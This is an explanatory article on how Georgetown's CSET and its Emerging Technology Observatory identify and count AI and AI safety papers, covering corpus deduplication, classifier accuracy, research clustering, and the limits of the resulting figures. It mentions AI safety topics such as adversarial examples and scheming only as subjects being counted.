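# How Christian Schoeberl and CSET count AI and AI safety research, and what the counts can show

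## The briefs and the corpus of papers behind them

Bibliometrics is the study of research through publication statistics, such as how many papers appear on a subject, who writes them, where the authors work, and which papers cite which. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses these statistics to compare countries and to follow fields such as artificial intelligence (AI). It publishes much of the data through the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a free public platform whose tools include the Map of Science, which displays groups of related papers, and the Research Almanac, a dashboard of totals by subject. CSET's analysts first had to identify which papers concern AI, because no library catalogue marks them. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) describes this problem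 as unsolved when CSET was founded in 2019.

Christian Schoeberl was one of the people who worked on it. CSET now lists him as a former senior data research analyst with a master's degree in public policy data analysis from Carnegie Mellon University. He also published there on drones, cloud computing and open-source code, but a handful of his works bear on counting AI research. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) compares four ways of finding AI papers and recommends a trained model for English text. *AI on AI* (2024), written with the same coauthors, tests OpenAI's GPT models as annotators of papers. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) uses groups of papers to prepare a workshop of experts on military AI. *Putting Explainable AI to the Test* (Mina Narayanan, Schoeberl and Tim G. J. Rudner; CSET, February 2025) reviews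 how researchers evaluate explanations of AI systems.

Schoeberl had a narrower role in the database behind these briefs. ETO's *Documentation* of the corpus credits him and James Dunham with developing article classifiers, and other colleagues with merging the records and identifying the organisations.

### Precision, recall and F1

A classifier here is a model that labels a paper as relevant to a subject or not, based on the paper's title and abstract. Two figures describe its errors. Precision is the share of papers labeled relevant that actually are, and recall is the share of relevant papers that are labeled relevant.

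Suppose a collection of 1,000 papers contains 100 about robotics. A classifier puts the label "robotics" on 80 papers, and 60 of those 80 really are about robotics. Its precision is 60 out of 80, or 75%, and its recall is 60 out of 100, or 60%. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower figure when they differ widely:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 67%

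For a total count, the balance between the two kinds of error matters as much as their size. The ratio of counted papers to true papers equals recall divided by precision, so the classifier in the example, with 75% precision and 60% recall, counts 80 robotics papers where there are 100. If precision were 60% and recall 75%, F1 would still be 67%, but the count would be 125. The total can be correct even when many labels are wrong, if the number of papers missed equals the number wrongly included.

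### From records to papers

CSET applies its classifiers to its merged corpus, which ETO calls the Merged Academic Corpus. It holds over 280 million articles, including preprints and working papers. Licences from commercial suppliers prevent CSET from releasing the raw records, so outsiders cannot repeat a count from scratch. But they can inspect some of the labels, because Aiken and colleagues published CSET's classifications for all the papers in OpenAlex, one of the corpus's open sources.

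The same paper often enters the corpus several times. Its authors post a preprint on arXiv, a conference publishes the final version, and two or three databases index both. Software has to match the records that describe the same paper before anyone can count papers.

The software first converts the characters of every title and abstract to a standard form and removes accents, formatting tags, punctuation, numbers and spaces. "Naïve Bayes, revisited" and "Naive Bayes revisited" both become "NaiveBayesrevisited" and therefore match. When matching papers, the software ignores any title, abstract or DOI (the permanent identifier a publisher assigns to a paper) that occurs more than ten times, because such entries tend to be short or generic and would link unrelated papers.

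ETO then presumes that two records are the same paper if any one of these conditions holds:

- They agree on at least two of four fields: normalised title, normalised abstract, list of references, DOI.
- They agree on one of those four fields and also on either the year or the authors' last names.
- Their combined titles and abstracts are nearly identical and they have the same year.

To find near-identical texts, the software computes a simhash of each text, a short fingerprint that changes little when the text changes slightly. It matches texts whose fingerprints differ in at most two places.

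CSET chose this rule after testing variants on pairs of records that human annotators had marked as true or false duplicates. The rule can still leave duplicates separate, which inflates a count, or merge different papers, which reduces it. *Our roadmap for the Map of Science and Merged Academic Corpus*, ETO's plan from 2022, describes both errors as already low, without giving a rate. Because normalising removes numbers, "Part 1" and "Part 2" of a study would end up with the same title, and the second condition would merge them if the same people wrote both parts. Duplicates can stay separate when their records have few fields filled in, or when a paper has a Chinese title in one database and an English title in another.

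The software then combines the matched records into a single description of the paper. It uses the earliest year in any source, so a 2021 preprint that a journal published in 2023 counts towards 2021. It takes the title and abstract from the most recent version. If the sources disagree about the venue, it keeps the name that comes last in alphabetical order, a choice ETO admits is semi-arbitrary. It also redirects citations to the merged papers, and the research clusters depend on those links.

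Identifying authors, organisations and countries takes more work. The software removes duplicate authors by comparing names, employers and identifiers. It then runs the employer's printed name through a model that CSET built to recognise different spellings of the same organisation. Where possible, the software attaches an identifier from ROR, a public registry of research organisations, and takes the country from the registry; otherwise the model supplies the country. Each paper keeps the affiliation printed on it, so if a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, her earlier papers still count as American. In the Research Almanac, a paper with authors in Texas and Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan, so the national totals add up to more than the number of papers.

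### How the sources changed

CSET has replaced most of its suppliers since the 2023 brief. The current list in ETO's documentation dates from an update in October 2025.

| Source | Schoeberl and colleagues, July 2023 | Probasco and Schoeberl, December 2024 | ETO, since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | yes | yes | yes |
| Papers with Code | yes | yes | yes |
| Web of Science | yes | yes | no |
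| Dimensions | yes | no | no |
| Microsoft Academic Graph | yes | no | no |
| China National Knowledge Infrastructure | yes | no | no |
| OpenAlex | no | yes | yes |
| The Lens | no | yes | yes |
| Semantic Scholar | no | yes | yes |
| Articles in the corpus | 72.6 million used, after filtering | 259 million | over 280 million |

Some of these changes probably did little harm. Microsoft closed its Academic Graph in 2021, and OpenAlex is widely regarded as the replacement. When CSET removed Web of Science, a commercial database, the corpus lost roughly 7% of its publications. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* (October 2025) reports that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures.

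The loss of China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), a major database of Chinese-language research, was much less even. CSET had included it on purpose. In CSET's July 2022 brief *Counting AI Research*, Daniel Chou stressed that the language of publication is critical to any count of AI papers. Chinese restrictions then cut off access. According to the updated version of *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023) by East View, CNKI's American distributor, ordinary subscribers could again download dissertations and conference proceedings by April 2024, but CNKI has not returned to CSET's list of sources.

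The gap in Chinese-language papers is hard to measure exactly. Of the papers that Schoeberl and colleagues analysed in 2023, 21% had a title or abstract in Chinese, 39% had an author at a Chinese institution, and 13% had an author at a US institution. In the present corpus, Chinese is still the most common language for abstracts after English, but it accounts for only 3% of them. The 21% and 3% are shares of different sets of papers, because the 2023 analysis covered a filtered set of recent ones, but that difference is unlikely to explain so large a drop.

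Restricting a count to English does not fully fix the comparison. Chinese journals often print an English abstract beside the Chinese one, and in 2023 about 19% of the papers that CSET's arXiv-trained classifier labelled as AI had Chinese text as well as English. If many of those records came only from CNKI, they are missing from the English totals too, which lowers China's count and leaves the American one almost unchanged. The Research Almanac covers only papers with an English title or abstract, so ETO's *Documentation* for it tells users not to draw definitive conclusions about China's overall output.

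Comparisons between years are also unreliable if the figures come from different versions of the corpus. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) took the publication counts in the 2023 and 2024 editions of its yearly AI Index from CSET. *AI Index Report 2023* (2023), for which CNKI was still among the sources, shows AI papers rising from 200,000 in 2010 to almost 500,000 in 2021. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) gives about 88,000 for 2010 and about 242,000 for 2022, up 1.1% from 2021. CSET's figure for 2021 therefore fell from almost 500,000 to about 240,000 between editions, and joining the two series would make AI research appear to have halved in 2022.

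The difference is plainly not slight, although the editors at HAI described it that way in a footnote. They attributed it to new methods and new sources, but gave no way to tell how much of it is due to CNKI. The two series differ less in growth than in totals. From 2010 to 2021, the number of papers multiplied by about 2.5 in the old series and about 2.7 in the new one.

### What the records contain

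A record in the corpus may contain little text. Only 41% of articles have an English abstract, 9% have one in another language, and 51% have none (the figures are rounded). English titles are more common, at 68% of articles. At least 27% of all articles therefore have an English title but no English abstract, and for those a classifier can use only the title. These percentages cover the whole corpus, which goes back to the 1700s. CSET runs its AI classifiers only on papers from 2010 onwards, and the proportion among those may well be different.

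The 2023 brief used a much smaller set, of 72,584,078 papers. Schoeberl and colleagues kept only papers from 2010 or later that cited, or were cited by, at least one other paper in the corpus. The date limit suits their training labels, which came from the AI categories of arXiv, where papers began to appear only around 2010. The citation requirement suits two of the four methods they compared. One assigned papers to research clusters by their citations, and the other used citations to estimate the subject of papers not in English, so neither could do much with an isolated paper. The requirement is a drawback for other uses of the figures, because it removes work that nobody has yet cited and whose own references the databases failed to capture.

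ETO could not find a country for 28% of the distinct organisations in the corpus. A small institute with one paper counts as much towards that share as a large university. In the 2023 set, the country was unknown for 23% of papers. Papers with no known country count in world totals but not in national ones.

The 2025 update added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries and corrected old ones, which lowered some published counts. A change in a country's total after October 2025 may therefore reflect better matching rather than a change in its research.

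Companies are hard to count because the corpus does not connect parts of an organisation to the whole. Papers from "Google Research" and "Google Cloud Services" may be listed under separate names, so a user who wants Google's output has to add them up. An organisation without an entry in the ROR registry also gets no type, so its papers are left out of any breakdown into universities, companies, nonprofits and governments. New organisations seem most likely to lack an entry.

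The corpus is also short of recent papers. CSET refreshes it weekly, but its suppliers take longer to collect new papers and their details, and ETO advises users to treat roughly the latest two years as incomplete. HAI's figure of 1.1% growth in 2022 came from data that CSET supplied in 2023, so missing papers may account for part of that apparent slowdown. In its 2026 update, *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, ETO extended the dashboard only to 2024. The delay matters most in fields that grow quickly. ETO reported in the same update that research on large language models grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, and in such a field the two missing years could hold a large part of everything ever written.

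The corpus contains only public work, and ETO says it cannot know how much military and commercial research is missing. Probasco and Schoeberl ran into this limit when they studied papers from the US Department of Defense, and thought that most of the extremely relevant research was probably classified or otherwise withheld. The corpus also omits research that a company keeps in-house, however many people work on it.

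## How a paper is labelled as AI or AI safety research

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI research, and a paper on detecting tumours may use machine learning without mentioning AI. The four methods that Schoeberl and colleagues compared in 2023 label different sets of papers as AI.

### Four ways to find AI papers

The simplest method is keyword search. In 2019 and 2020 CSET's analysts drew up a list of 104 English and 35 Chinese terms, including "deep learning", "speech recognition" and "image processing", and counted every paper whose title or abstract contained at least one. Such a list is easy to use but goes out of date. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) tested an earlier list of 100 English terms against arXiv's subject tags. The list did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET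 wrote it, with an F1 of 61%, and did steadily worse on older papers.

Fields of study are subject categories that Microsoft developed for its Academic Graph. Software converts each paper's text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning. It also creates an embedding for each field, using Wikipedia articles and the academic works they cite. A paper scores higher for a field when their embeddings are closer. Schoeberl and colleagues counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among its three highest-scoring subfields.

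The arXiv classifier uses the subject tags that authors choose when they upload papers to arXiv, which volunteer editors review. CSET treated six categories as AI: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems and robotics. All other arXiv papers served as examples of research that is not AI. CSET then trained SPECTER, a language model already adapted to scientific papers and their citations, to predict from a title and abstract whether a paper belonged to the AI group. Authors and editors therefore define AI by what they put into the six categories, so CSET doesn't have to write a definition. The definition changes when CSET retrains the model on newer papers.

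The last method uses research clusters, which are groups of papers that cite each other heavily. Schoeberl and colleagues classified English papers with a 2019 version of the arXiv classifier and Chinese papers with keywords. If most papers in a cluster were classified as AI, they counted every paper in it as AI. This method can include papers in any language, but it misses an AI paper in a mostly medical cluster.

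| Method | Papers found in the corpus | Recall on top conference papers | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Chinese papers per US paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2,489,773 | 50% | 79% | 62% | 3.4 |
| Fields of study | 2,719,355 | 44% | 80% | 64% | 3.2 |
| arXiv classifier | 2,711,210 | 81% | 89% | 87% | 2.7 |
| Majority-AI clusters | 1,733,379 | 76% | 89% | 72% | 2.7 |

Three of the totals are similar, but the methods mostly found different papers. About 5 million papers were labelled as AI by at least one method, but only 595,000 by all four. Of the papers found by the keyword search, 28% were not found by any other method. The clusters and the arXiv classifier matched most closely, with the classifier also finding 70% of the papers in the AI clusters. Some of that agreement is expected, because an earlier version of the classifier was used to choose which clusters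 counted as AI.

The last column of the table matters most for policy. Of the papers that keyword search found, 44% had an author at a Chinese institution and 13% at a US institution, a ratio of about 3.4. In the clusters, the shares were 35% and 13%, a ratio of about 2.7. China had roughly 1.1 million AI papers when counted by keywords and 600,000 when counted by clusters. Two analysts could therefore both use the same corpus correctly and report very different Chinese leads.

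Language explains only part of this difference. The arXiv classifier works only on English text, while the keyword list includes Chinese terms, so keyword search can find papers written only in Chinese. But about 4% of the keyword results had no English text, and even if all of those papers came from China, removing them would lower the ratio only to about 3.1. The rest of the difference comes from which English-language papers each method selects.

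### How far to trust the arXiv classifier

Schoeberl and colleagues recommended the arXiv classifier for English text. They could not measure its precision or recall on the merged corpus because the corpus has no true labels to compare with, so they relied on two smaller collections instead.

One test used 234,353 arXiv papers that CSET had kept out of training. This test favours the classifier, which had learned from the same kind of papers and the same editors' tags. About 16% of the test papers were AI, a much higher share than in science as a whole. The published scores imply that the classifier wrongly labelled about 2% of the non-AI papers as AI. The corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues searched held some 60 million non-AI papers with English text. If the classifier also mislabelled 2% of those, about 1.2 million of its 2.7 million AI labels would be wrong.

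The real error rate is probably much lower, because a study of potato blight is easier to rule out than a paper on signal processing. From the start, Dunham and colleagues expected AI papers to be rarer outside arXiv, and they did not run their models on subject categories that had little in common with arXiv's. But ETO now runs the classifier on every paper since 2010 with an English title or abstract.

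The other collection was 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. Testing on it could overstate or understate the classifier's accuracy. Many of the papers are also on arXiv, so the classifier may have seen them in training. But some of the papers it missed were reasonable to leave out, such as a 2013 study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace. Few people would call that study AI research.

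The current classifier may miss a larger share of older papers than of recent ones, which would make counts based on it exaggerate how fast AI research has grown. About 80% of the AI papers in the arXiv training data date from 2018 or later, and Dunham and colleagues found that their first model did better on recent papers than on old ones.

Schoeberl and colleagues recommended keyword search for Chinese text, although they had not directly evaluated the Chinese terms, and the English terms found only half of the conference papers. A comparison of China and the United States that follows this advice therefore labels some of China's papers with a method of unknown accuracy.

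### What ETO counts as AI safety

The problem is harder for AI safety, because arXiv has no category for it. ETO wrote its own definition with CSET's subject experts. Research counts if its main subject is how to make AI systems do their intended job in real-world conditions with minimal adverse side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, and the testing and monitoring of deployed systems. The boundaries are quite specific:

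| Area | Usually counts | Usually does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness and ethics | Methods for making a system follow a specific idea of fairness | Arguments about what fairness is |
| Performance | Resistance to malicious or unfamiliar inputs | General gains in accuracy or efficiency |
| Governance | Measures that directly affect how a system behaves in use | Most public policy research |
| Side effects | Harm that results directly from a system's actions | Wider effects, such as AI destabilising governments |
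| Data | Removing bias from training data | Most work on privacy-preserving machine learning |
| Security | Monitoring and control of AI systems | AI that prevents crime or detects intruders |
| Writing about the field | Reviews of safety techniques | Research agendas, surveys of researchers, bibliometrics |

ETO describes the definition as intentionally broad. A method for explaining a credit-scoring model's decisions and a method for keeping a future system from deceiving its developers both count as safety research. An agenda of open problems in preventing such deception would usually not count. ETO warns that people with a narrower idea of safety, such as those mainly concerned with long-term risks, may be thinking of a different set of research.

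### How the AI safety classifier works

The AI safety classifier runs only on papers that already have an AI label. To build it, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety research or not. Other CSET researchers independently marked 256 of these papers using the same written definition, and the two judgements agreed in 75% of cases. Some of the classifier's apparent errors must therefore reflect this kind of disagreement over how to apply the definition.

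ETO had only a few thousand training examples, so it used weak supervision, in which developers write many rough rules and software combines them. ETO's team wrote 83 rules, of which 69 checked a paper's record for particular words, text patterns or dates. One such rule might mark a paper as safety research if its abstract contains "adversarial example". The other 14 rules used groups of papers with similar wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set.

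A commercial platform called Snorkel Flow then combined the rules into a provisional label for each paper, including 15,000 AI papers that nobody had marked by hand. ETO trained a statistical model on the provisional labels and tested it on hand-marked papers. Precision was 73.1% and recall was 79.8%. If ETO split the hand-marked papers evenly across its development, training and validation sets, the test used about 420 of them. Chance alone could then move either figure by about seven percentage points.

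### What the 2% share could mean

According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, AI safety makes up only about 2% of AI research. The measured precision of 73% comes from a very different mix of papers, so it doesn't show that 73% of the papers in that 2% are about safety.

ETO's scores reveal that mix. The F1 for safety papers was 76.3%, and the average of that figure and the F1 for all other papers was 82.5%. The F1 for the other papers must therefore be 88.7%, and these scores fit together only if about 31% of the validation papers were about safety. The high share makes sense, because ETO drew many of the papers from places where safety research was likely to appear, such as specialised workshops. (It also makes the annotators' 75% agreement look less impressive: two people who each marked 31% of papers at random would agree 57% of the time.)

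The false-positive rate is the share of non-safety papers that the classifier wrongly labels as safety. It was about 13% on the validation papers. Across all AI papers it must be below about 2%, since the classifier labels only 2% of them as safety. ETO has not published the actual rate for all AI papers.

Take 100,000 AI papers, of which the classifier labels 2,000 as safety research, and suppose that its recall is still 79.8%. Let S be the true number of safety papers and f the false-positive rate. The labelled papers consist of the safety papers that the classifier finds and the other papers that it labels by mistake:

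2,000 = 0.798 × S + f × (100,000 − S)

Solving for S gives:

S = (2,000 − 100,000 × f) / (0.798 − f)

| False-positive rate | True safety papers | True share | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,506 | 2.5% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1,892 | 1.9% | 75% |
| 1% | 1,269 | 1.3% | 51% |

The published share of 2% is about right if the false-positive rate is near 0.5%, but the validation results don't show that it is. A rate of 1% would be excellent for most classifiers, but here it would mean that half of the labels are wrong and that the true share is about half what it would be at a rate of zero.

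Recall for safety papers depends on two classifiers, because a paper has to pass both. The arXiv classifier finds 87% of AI papers on arXiv, and the safety classifier finds 79.8% of safety papers. If their errors are independent, together they find about 69% of safety papers (0.87 × 0.798). If they tend to miss the same papers, the figure could be as high as 80%. It could also be lower than 69% if the arXiv classifier finds a smaller share of safety papers than of other AI papers. That is plausible for papers on governance or user training, which ETO's definition includes but which read less like typical machine learning papers.

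### Language models as annotators

Labelling papers by hand is slow, so CSET has also tested whether chatbots can do it. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) gave titles and abstracts from arXiv to OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and asked them whether each paper was about AI. Telling the models to act as a reader, a researcher or an expert made almost no difference. Adding an instruction to choose "AI" only when confident raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from below 80% to above 90%.

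With the best prompts, GPT-4 matched arXiv's tags for 94% of papers, compared with 96% for the trained classifier. Most arXiv papers are not about AI, which makes high scores easier to reach. If the sample had the usual mix of papers, a model that always answered "not AI" would score about 84%. Toney-Wails and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 might have memorised some of the data, because it was 98% accurate on papers that arXiv files under artificial intelligence.

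They then had GPT label about 76,000 papers from OpenAlex and trained a new classifier on those labels. The new classifier found 82% of the papers from the 13 conferences, while the arXiv classifier found 73%. The 2023 brief gave 81% for the arXiv classifier, but it used a larger set of papers from the same conferences, which probably explains much of the difference between 81% and 73%.

The new GPT-trained classifier's lead is hard to interpret. Every paper in this test counts as AI, so a classifier that labelled everything as AI would find 100% of them. One of the largest gains was at SIGIR, an information retrieval conference, where the share found rose from 21% to 59%. Information retrieval is not one of the six arXiv categories that CSET treats as AI, so the new classifier may be applying a broader definition of AI.

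CSET still labels AI papers with models trained on arXiv data, but it uses a chatbot for two newer subjects. Aiken and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary. On a hand-labelled sample, this method had 88% precision and 100% recall for papers on developing large language models, and 86% precision and 73% recall for papers on chip design and fabrication.

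Counts can change a lot even when the labelling method scores well on a sample. Aiken and colleagues counted 58,764 papers on large language models since 2010, while ETO's 2026 update reported more than 130,000 for 2019 to 2024. 2024 papers added to the corpus late probably explain some of the increase, but ETO did not give a reason.

Others have since used a language model to label safety papers directly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, covers 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. DeepSeek V4 Flash classified them from their titles and abstracts, and put 4.2% of all the papers and 8.3% of those from 2026 in the safety category. The post's definition of safety is narrower than ETO's, with fairness in one separate category and reliability and explainability in another. Its higher share is compatible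 with ETO's 2% because the post covers only top conferences and includes more recent years.

The post points to a possible weakness in ETO's classifier. Research on scheming by AI models and tests for dangerous capabilities barely existed at these conferences in the early years and grew later. ETO launched its safety labels in 2023, and its log of major changes lists no later revision of the safety classifier. Most of the 83 rules depend on keywords or dates, so they may miss newer topics just as CSET's old keyword lists missed AI papers from other years. If so, ETO's counts would understate recent growth in safety research.

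### Checking the labels from outside

Outsiders can test much of this with CSET's public labels for OpenAlex papers, a dataset that ETO calls the Emerging Technology Overlay and updates monthly. The version that CSET posted on the data repository Zenodo is a 1.9-gigabyte download. Papers labelled as AI are marked true or false for AI safety. Other papers have no value because the safety classifier didn't run on them.

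Precision would be fairly easy to check. Someone could estimate it to within about five percentage points by reading the abstracts of 300 random papers marked true and counting how many fit ETO's definition. Recall would take much more work, because missed safety papers are rare among the papers marked false. In the calculation above, 1,000 papers marked false would include only about three to five that the classifier had missed. A full check would also have to sample the papers marked neither true nor false, since they include any safety papers that the arXiv classifier rejected.

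## How papers are grouped into research clusters

CSET groups papers into research clusters by the citations between them, whereas its classifiers label each paper using its title and abstract. A paper on fooling image recognition may never use the word "safety", but if it cites thirty papers on the same topic, it will probably be in the same cluster as them.

### Links between papers

The clusters start from a network in which each paper is a point and lines join related papers. In the version used for Schoeberl's 2023 and 2024 briefs, a line meant that one paper cited the other. CSET's *Gauging impact with the Map of Science and bibliometrics* (2024), a slide deck listing him as a contact, describes the clusters as "based solely on citation patterns". The original method is set out in *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* by Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues (2021), who started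 from 54.7 million articles with at least one reference and at least one citation, and recorded about 1.4 billion citation links.

Since December 2025 the network has also included links between papers with similar text. A multilingual model turns each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, and software links the paper to the ten others with the closest embeddings. ETO made the change because citations alone sometimes put unrelated papers together. ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* says an old cluster might contain "wildly different themes" just because one article cited another.

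The code repository for CSET's *Map of Science* explains how the software balances the two kinds of link. A citation has a weight of 1/N, where N is the number of references in the citing paper, so a review with 200 references doesn't overwhelm a short paper with ten. The software adds up all the citation weights (Wc) and all the text weights (Wt), then chooses a number α that makes the two totals equal:

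α × Wc = (1 − α) × Wt

If the citation weights add up to 10 and the text weights to 30, α is 0.75, and each kind of link contributes 7.5. That balance holds for the network as a whole, but a paper whose references are missing from the databases is still grouped mostly by its text.

### The Leiden algorithm

CSET divides the network with the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the grouping with the highest modularity. Modularity measures how many more links fall inside clusters than would do so if the links were random. The standard formula is:

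Q = Σ [ Lc / m − γ × (Kc / 2m)² ]

The sum runs over all clusters. Lc is the number of links inside cluster c, m is the number of links in the whole network, and Kc is the number of link ends attached to the cluster's papers. In a weighted network, sums of link weights replace these counts. γ is the resolution, and a higher value produces smaller clusters.

For example, eight papers joined by ten links might be split into two groups of four, with four links inside each group and two between them. Each group then has ten of the 20 link ends. If γ is 1, each group's term is 4/10 − (10/20)² = 0.15, and Q is 0.30. If all eight papers formed one cluster, Q would be zero.

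The algorithm doesn't discover how large a research area is. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried 20 starting values for the resolution and settled on one that gave clusters of several hundred papers, the size they wanted. The algorithm also has a random component, so two runs on the same network can put a paper in different clusters. ETO now deals with this in several steps:

1. Screen out papers with too few connections.
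2. Run the Leiden algorithm five times with different random seeds.
3. Drop unstable links, meaning those whose two papers shared a cluster in fewer than three of the five runs.
4. Run the algorithm again on the remaining papers and links.
5. Dissolve every cluster with fewer than 50 papers and move each of its papers to the remaining cluster with the strongest connection to it.
6. Attach the papers from step 1 to clusters in the same way.

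The code repository gives a looser version of step 3 that keeps a link between two papers if they shared a cluster even once. On average, fewer than 1% of papers change cluster between runs of the full procedure.

The current Map has nearly 92,000 clusters, compared with 126,915 in the 2021 study and 85,643 in Probasco and Schoeberl's brief. The differences reflect changes in data and settings, so they don't show whether science has become more or less specialised.

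### How soon a new topic can have its own cluster

ETO adds new papers to existing clusters roughly every month, but it creates new clusters only when it repeats the whole procedure. Probasco and Schoeberl wrote that this happens every two years and warned that very new research may be assigned to an older cluster in the meantime.

The screening rule could make the wait much longer. According to ETO, a paper passes the first step if it meets either of these conditions:

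- It cites at least ten articles and came out more than four years ago.
- It cites at least one article, at least one article cites it, and it came out more than 1,000 days ago.

Read literally, this means that a paper must be at least about 2.7 years old to help form a cluster. For clusters drawn in December 2025, the cut-off would be March 2023. Most papers on scheming by language models are newer than that, so they could only join clusters that had formed around older work. A topic that just missed one update might not get its own cluster for almost five years.

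But the rule may be misworded. The 2021 method had no age limit, and the code repository doesn't mention one. The four-year condition is also odd as written, because it adds only old papers that nobody has cited. "Less than four years ago" would make more sense, because it would include recent papers that haven't had time to collect citations. ETO has repeated the same wording in two versions of its documentation, so it is unclear whether the wording is a mistake. Finding a cluster in the Map whose most connected papers all date from 2024 or later would suggest that it is, because such a cluster could hardly have formed under the literal rule.

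### When a cluster counts as AI

CSET counts a cluster as AI research if the share of its papers that the classifier labels as AI meets a threshold. In 2023, Schoeberl and colleagues required a majority. The current Map's artificial intelligence filter shows clusters in which at least 10% of the papers from the past five years have the label. ETO also uses 10% for its AI safety filter, and users can change either threshold.

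In a July 2021 snapshot for CSET, Autumn Toney examined which clusters different thresholds would select. She sorted clusters into bands by their share of AI papers and checked how many belonged to computer science. For the higher bands, she also described the fastest-growing cluster from another discipline.

| AI papers in the cluster | Clusters in computer science | Example from another discipline | Majority rule | 10% filter |
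|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 0%, up to 5% | 10% | | no | no |
| 5% to 10% | 40% | | no | no |
| 10% to 25% | 59% | How marketing affects consumer choice | no | yes |
| 25% to 50% | 82% | Adaptive teaching of engineering and accounting | no | yes |
| 50% to 75% | 95% | Detecting skin cancer in images | yes | yes |
| 75% to 100% | 99% | Robust estimators in mathematics | yes | yes |

The majority rule mostly selects research on AI itself and leaves out many of its applications. The 10% filter includes the applications, but up to 90% of the papers in a cluster that passes may have nothing to do with AI. That is fine for browsing, but counting every paper in the selected clusters would badly inflate the total.

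Even the majority rule gets many individual papers wrong. Suppose two clusters have 400 papers each, and 60% of the papers in the first and 45% in the second are about AI. The rule counts every paper in the first cluster and none in the second. The total of 400 is close to the true 420, but it includes 160 papers that aren't about AI and omits 180 that are.

Clusters near the threshold can also move above or below it when the algorithm runs again. Rahkovsky and colleagues used several random versions of the map to test a model that forecast which clusters would grow fast. They scored the model from 0 to 1 by dividing the number of correct forecasts by the number of clusters that it picked or that grew fast. Across the versions, scores for all clusters ranged from 0.16 to 0.19, but scores for AI clusters ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because each version had a different set of AI clusters.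 That test predates the more stable method that CSET introduced in August 2021.

A 10% threshold is fairly high for safety research. ETO labels only about 2% of AI papers as safety research, so a cluster that passes the filter has at least five times the usual share of safety papers. The filter leaves out safety papers that are spread thinly through larger clusters.

### Looking for AI safety clusters

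CSET searched the clusters for AI safety research before it had a classifier for the subject. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) looked for work on robustness (whether a system keeps working under attack or in unfamiliar conditions), interpretability (understanding how a model works inside) and reward learning (having a system learn what its goal should be).

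Toner and Acharya began with keywords such as "adversarial example", "interpretab*" and "inverse reinforcement learning". They left out "distributional shift", although it describes a central safety problem, because papers across machine learning use the phrase. The search found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. They then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and rejected clusters on other subjects, including spelling correction and electronic health records, which left 13. Finally, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each and kept the eight clusters where at least 40% of papers seemed relevant.

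| Area | Main content of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Explaining models, especially neural networks | 3,521 | 86% |
| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
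| Reward learning | Robots that learn from and work with people | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inverse reinforcement learning and human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The eight clusters contain 15,197 papers. The estimated share of relevant papers in each cluster has a margin of error of ten percentage points, and the brief's main text and appendix give different figures for two clusters. Multiplying each cluster's size by that share gives about 12,400 to 12,700 relevant papers, so roughly one paper in six was about something else.

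Toner and Acharya compared the 15,197 papers with the 1.9 million papers in all majority-AI clusters and suggested that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. ETO later put the share at 2%, but it uses a broader definition and labels papers one at a time, so the higher figure doesn't mean that the share doubled.

The two authors called their work exploratory and warned that it rested on subjective judgements. Reward learning was the hardest area to judge. Much of the research in those clusters came from robotics and often aimed to make robots respond better to individual users. The authors included research on robots that imitate human demonstrations, but called that a borderline decision.

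They also expected many relevant papers to be in other clusters. For example, a paper on reward learning that uses deep reinforcement learning might be in a large cluster about deep reinforcement learning. They estimated that the five clusters they rejected in the last step would add only about 530 relevant papers, so most of the relevant papers they missed are probably in clusters they never sampled.

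A threshold can exclude relevant papers from the count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that turned worries about AI risk into technical research problems, was in a cluster of 1,268 papers on the future of AI. Toner and Acharya judged 41% of that cluster relevant, but fewer than half of its papers counted as AI, so it did not meet the first threshold. They described the cluster in an appendix and left it out of the total.

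CSET redrew the map in August 2021, so the cluster numbers in the brief were already out of date when it was published in February 2022. The brief lists the closest matches in the new version. CSET has redrawn the clusters at least twice since then, and ETO says the current ones don't correspond one-to-one to their predecessors. Readers therefore can't trace how these eight areas have developed just by looking them up in today's Map.

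### Showing clusters to experts

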